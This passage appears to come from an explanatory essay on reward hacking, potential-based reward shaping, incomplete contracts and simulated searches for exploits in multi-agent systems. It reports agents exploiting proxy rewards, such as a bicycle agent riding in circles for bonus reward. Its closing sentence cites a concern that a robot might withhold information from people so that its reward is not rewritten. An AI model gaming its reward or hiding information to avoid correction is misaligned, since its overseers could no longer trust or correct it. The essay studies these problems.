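A hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. A proxy can also count as hackable because of behaviour that scores badly on it but very well on the true reward, and training is unlikely to find such behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which will probably not solve climate change along the way. They call their definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes a definition based on how well a proxy correlates with the true reward.

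The theorem is about a single agent, but it also applies to agents that share an environment if we hold everyone else's policy fixed and let the two reward functions be the agent's and its neighbour's. Unless one of the rewards is the same whatever the agent does, or both rank all its policies in the same order, the agent can change its policy in some way that benefits itself and harms the neighbour. The harm may be tiny, and the agent may never find the change. But a designer cannot rule out such changes through the choice of reward alone, unless the agent's goals match the neighbour's exactly. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting which policies are available or how hard the agent optimises.

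### Extra rewards that cancel out

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, and agents may then pursue the extra rewards for their own sake. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for progress towards a goal, so it learned to ride in circles and keep collecting that reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a rating Φ(*s*), called its potential, for how promising it is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives

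*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. If *γ* is 1, moving from a state rated 2 to one rated 7 earns 5, and going back costs 5, so riding in circles earns nothing. With *γ* below 1, the extra rewards over an endless run add up to

∑ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>[*γ*Φ(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)] = −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

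because every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs. The total depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environments.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended this result to several agents. Whatever the others do, an agent's total reward changes by the same constant, so its best response doesn't change and the game keeps the same equilibria. But the extra reward works like initial beliefs about which states are valuable, so it affects what the agents try first and which equilibrium they reach.

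To demonstrate this, the researchers had two agents learn a game with a safe outcome worth 9 and a risky option. If the agents took the risk, they got 10 for then choosing the same action and −10 for choosing different ones. Without extra rewards, they reached the best outcome 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 100 per cent with potentials that encouraged coordination and fell to zero with potentials that encouraged a mismatch, in which case the agents settled for the safe 9. They never settled on mismatching, because that was not an equilibrium. But when the researchers gave a bonus for mismatching that did not follow the formula, the agents learned to mismatch every time.

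Both agents received the same payoff in that game, so neither gained at the other's expense. That can change if, for example, two companies' agents have to agree on a data format. Format A is worth 3 to the first company and 1 to the second, format B is worth 1 and 3, and a mismatch is worth nothing. Agreeing on either format is an equilibrium. If the agents would otherwise reach each one half the time, both companies average 2. An extra reward that steers them to A every time gives the first company 3 and the second 1, although the equilibria and the total are unchanged. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) treats the choice between equilibria as a separate problem and proposes choosing the potentials to reach the most efficient one. That would not settle this case, because A and B are equally efficient.

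Keeping the equilibria is not always good either. *ARMS* (2026), a method for shaping several agents' rewards automatically, still relies on a guarantee that they stay the same. That makes sense when the original game is sound but hard to learn. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, and no potential can change that. The contract that fined defectors 1.5 worked because it changed the equilibrium.

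### Judging conduct by the rule's purpose

If designers cannot close every loophole, they can ask someone to judge conduct by the rule's purpose, as courts already do with contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract that does not cover every situation. They explain that contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee everything, writing down all they do foresee costs too much, and courts cannot verify some of what matters to the parties. They conclude that misspecified rewards are also "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

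Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either walks around it. The worker knows that the contract has implied terms, and that breaking the vase could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out such terms from the laws and customs around them.

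People may not know in advance what they are allowed to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe variations in which the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase is sacred to the patients who need it, and concede that there is often "no easy answer". In a shared environment, the parties may also have relied on different ideas of the purpose. In the Ethereum case, the judge did not think frustrating the spirit of a design was enough for fraud. That caution seems right when the penalty is prison, but less compelling when it is a lost tournament or a rejected piece of code.

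A more modest remedy from contract theory is to pay less for what is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the example of a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which gives them a reason to persuade customers that their cars need repairs. A fixed wage removes that reason, though it also weakens the incentive to work hard.

### Searching for exploits in advance

Designers can also have simulated agents look for exploits before real agents do. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) describes an early system for designing incentives this way. A planning agent rewarded and punished two learners, predicting how each reward or punishment would change what they learned next. With the planner, the learners cooperated in three kinds of social dilemma where they had otherwise failed to. In some games they kept cooperating after the researchers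 switched the planner off, but in others they needed continued rewards and punishments.

This was a test of incentives more than a search for exploits. Each learner could only cooperate or defect, so it could not discover a third option the designers had overlooked. The learned tax planner faced more inventive agents, which did find a way to pay less tax, but they could use only what the simulation contained.

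There is also a mathematical limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of Skalse and colleagues' theorem for simulations. Unless a simulation is trivial or ranks all policies exactly as reality does, there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round, provided the agent can vary its probabilities freely. Small mistakes matter less than large ones, so the paper also derives a "safe horizon", which is how far ahead an agent can plan before large mistakes become possible:

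*H* = ½[1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)]

Here *δ* is the largest error in the simulation's probabilities for what happens next, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Over at most *H* steps, no policy can beat another by more than *ε* in the simulation and lose to it by more than *ε* in reality. If *ε* = 1 and *δ* is one percentage point, *H* is 11. Raising *H* to 101 would require *δ* to be 100 times smaller.

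For a new rule, the error may be much larger than that, because the rule itself changes how people behave. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a policy based on a model of past behaviour can fail once people adapt to it. A simulation can therefore reveal exploits but cannot rule them out. It can also raise false alarms by revealing exploits that would not work in reality, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek.

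Trying a rule on real participants avoids some of these errors. Housman tested the war-game rules this way in consolation rounds. But a low-stakes trial gives people little reason to search hard for exploits, and anyone who finds one has a reason to save it for later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a similar concern about advanced AI systems. A robot that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information from them to keep its current one.
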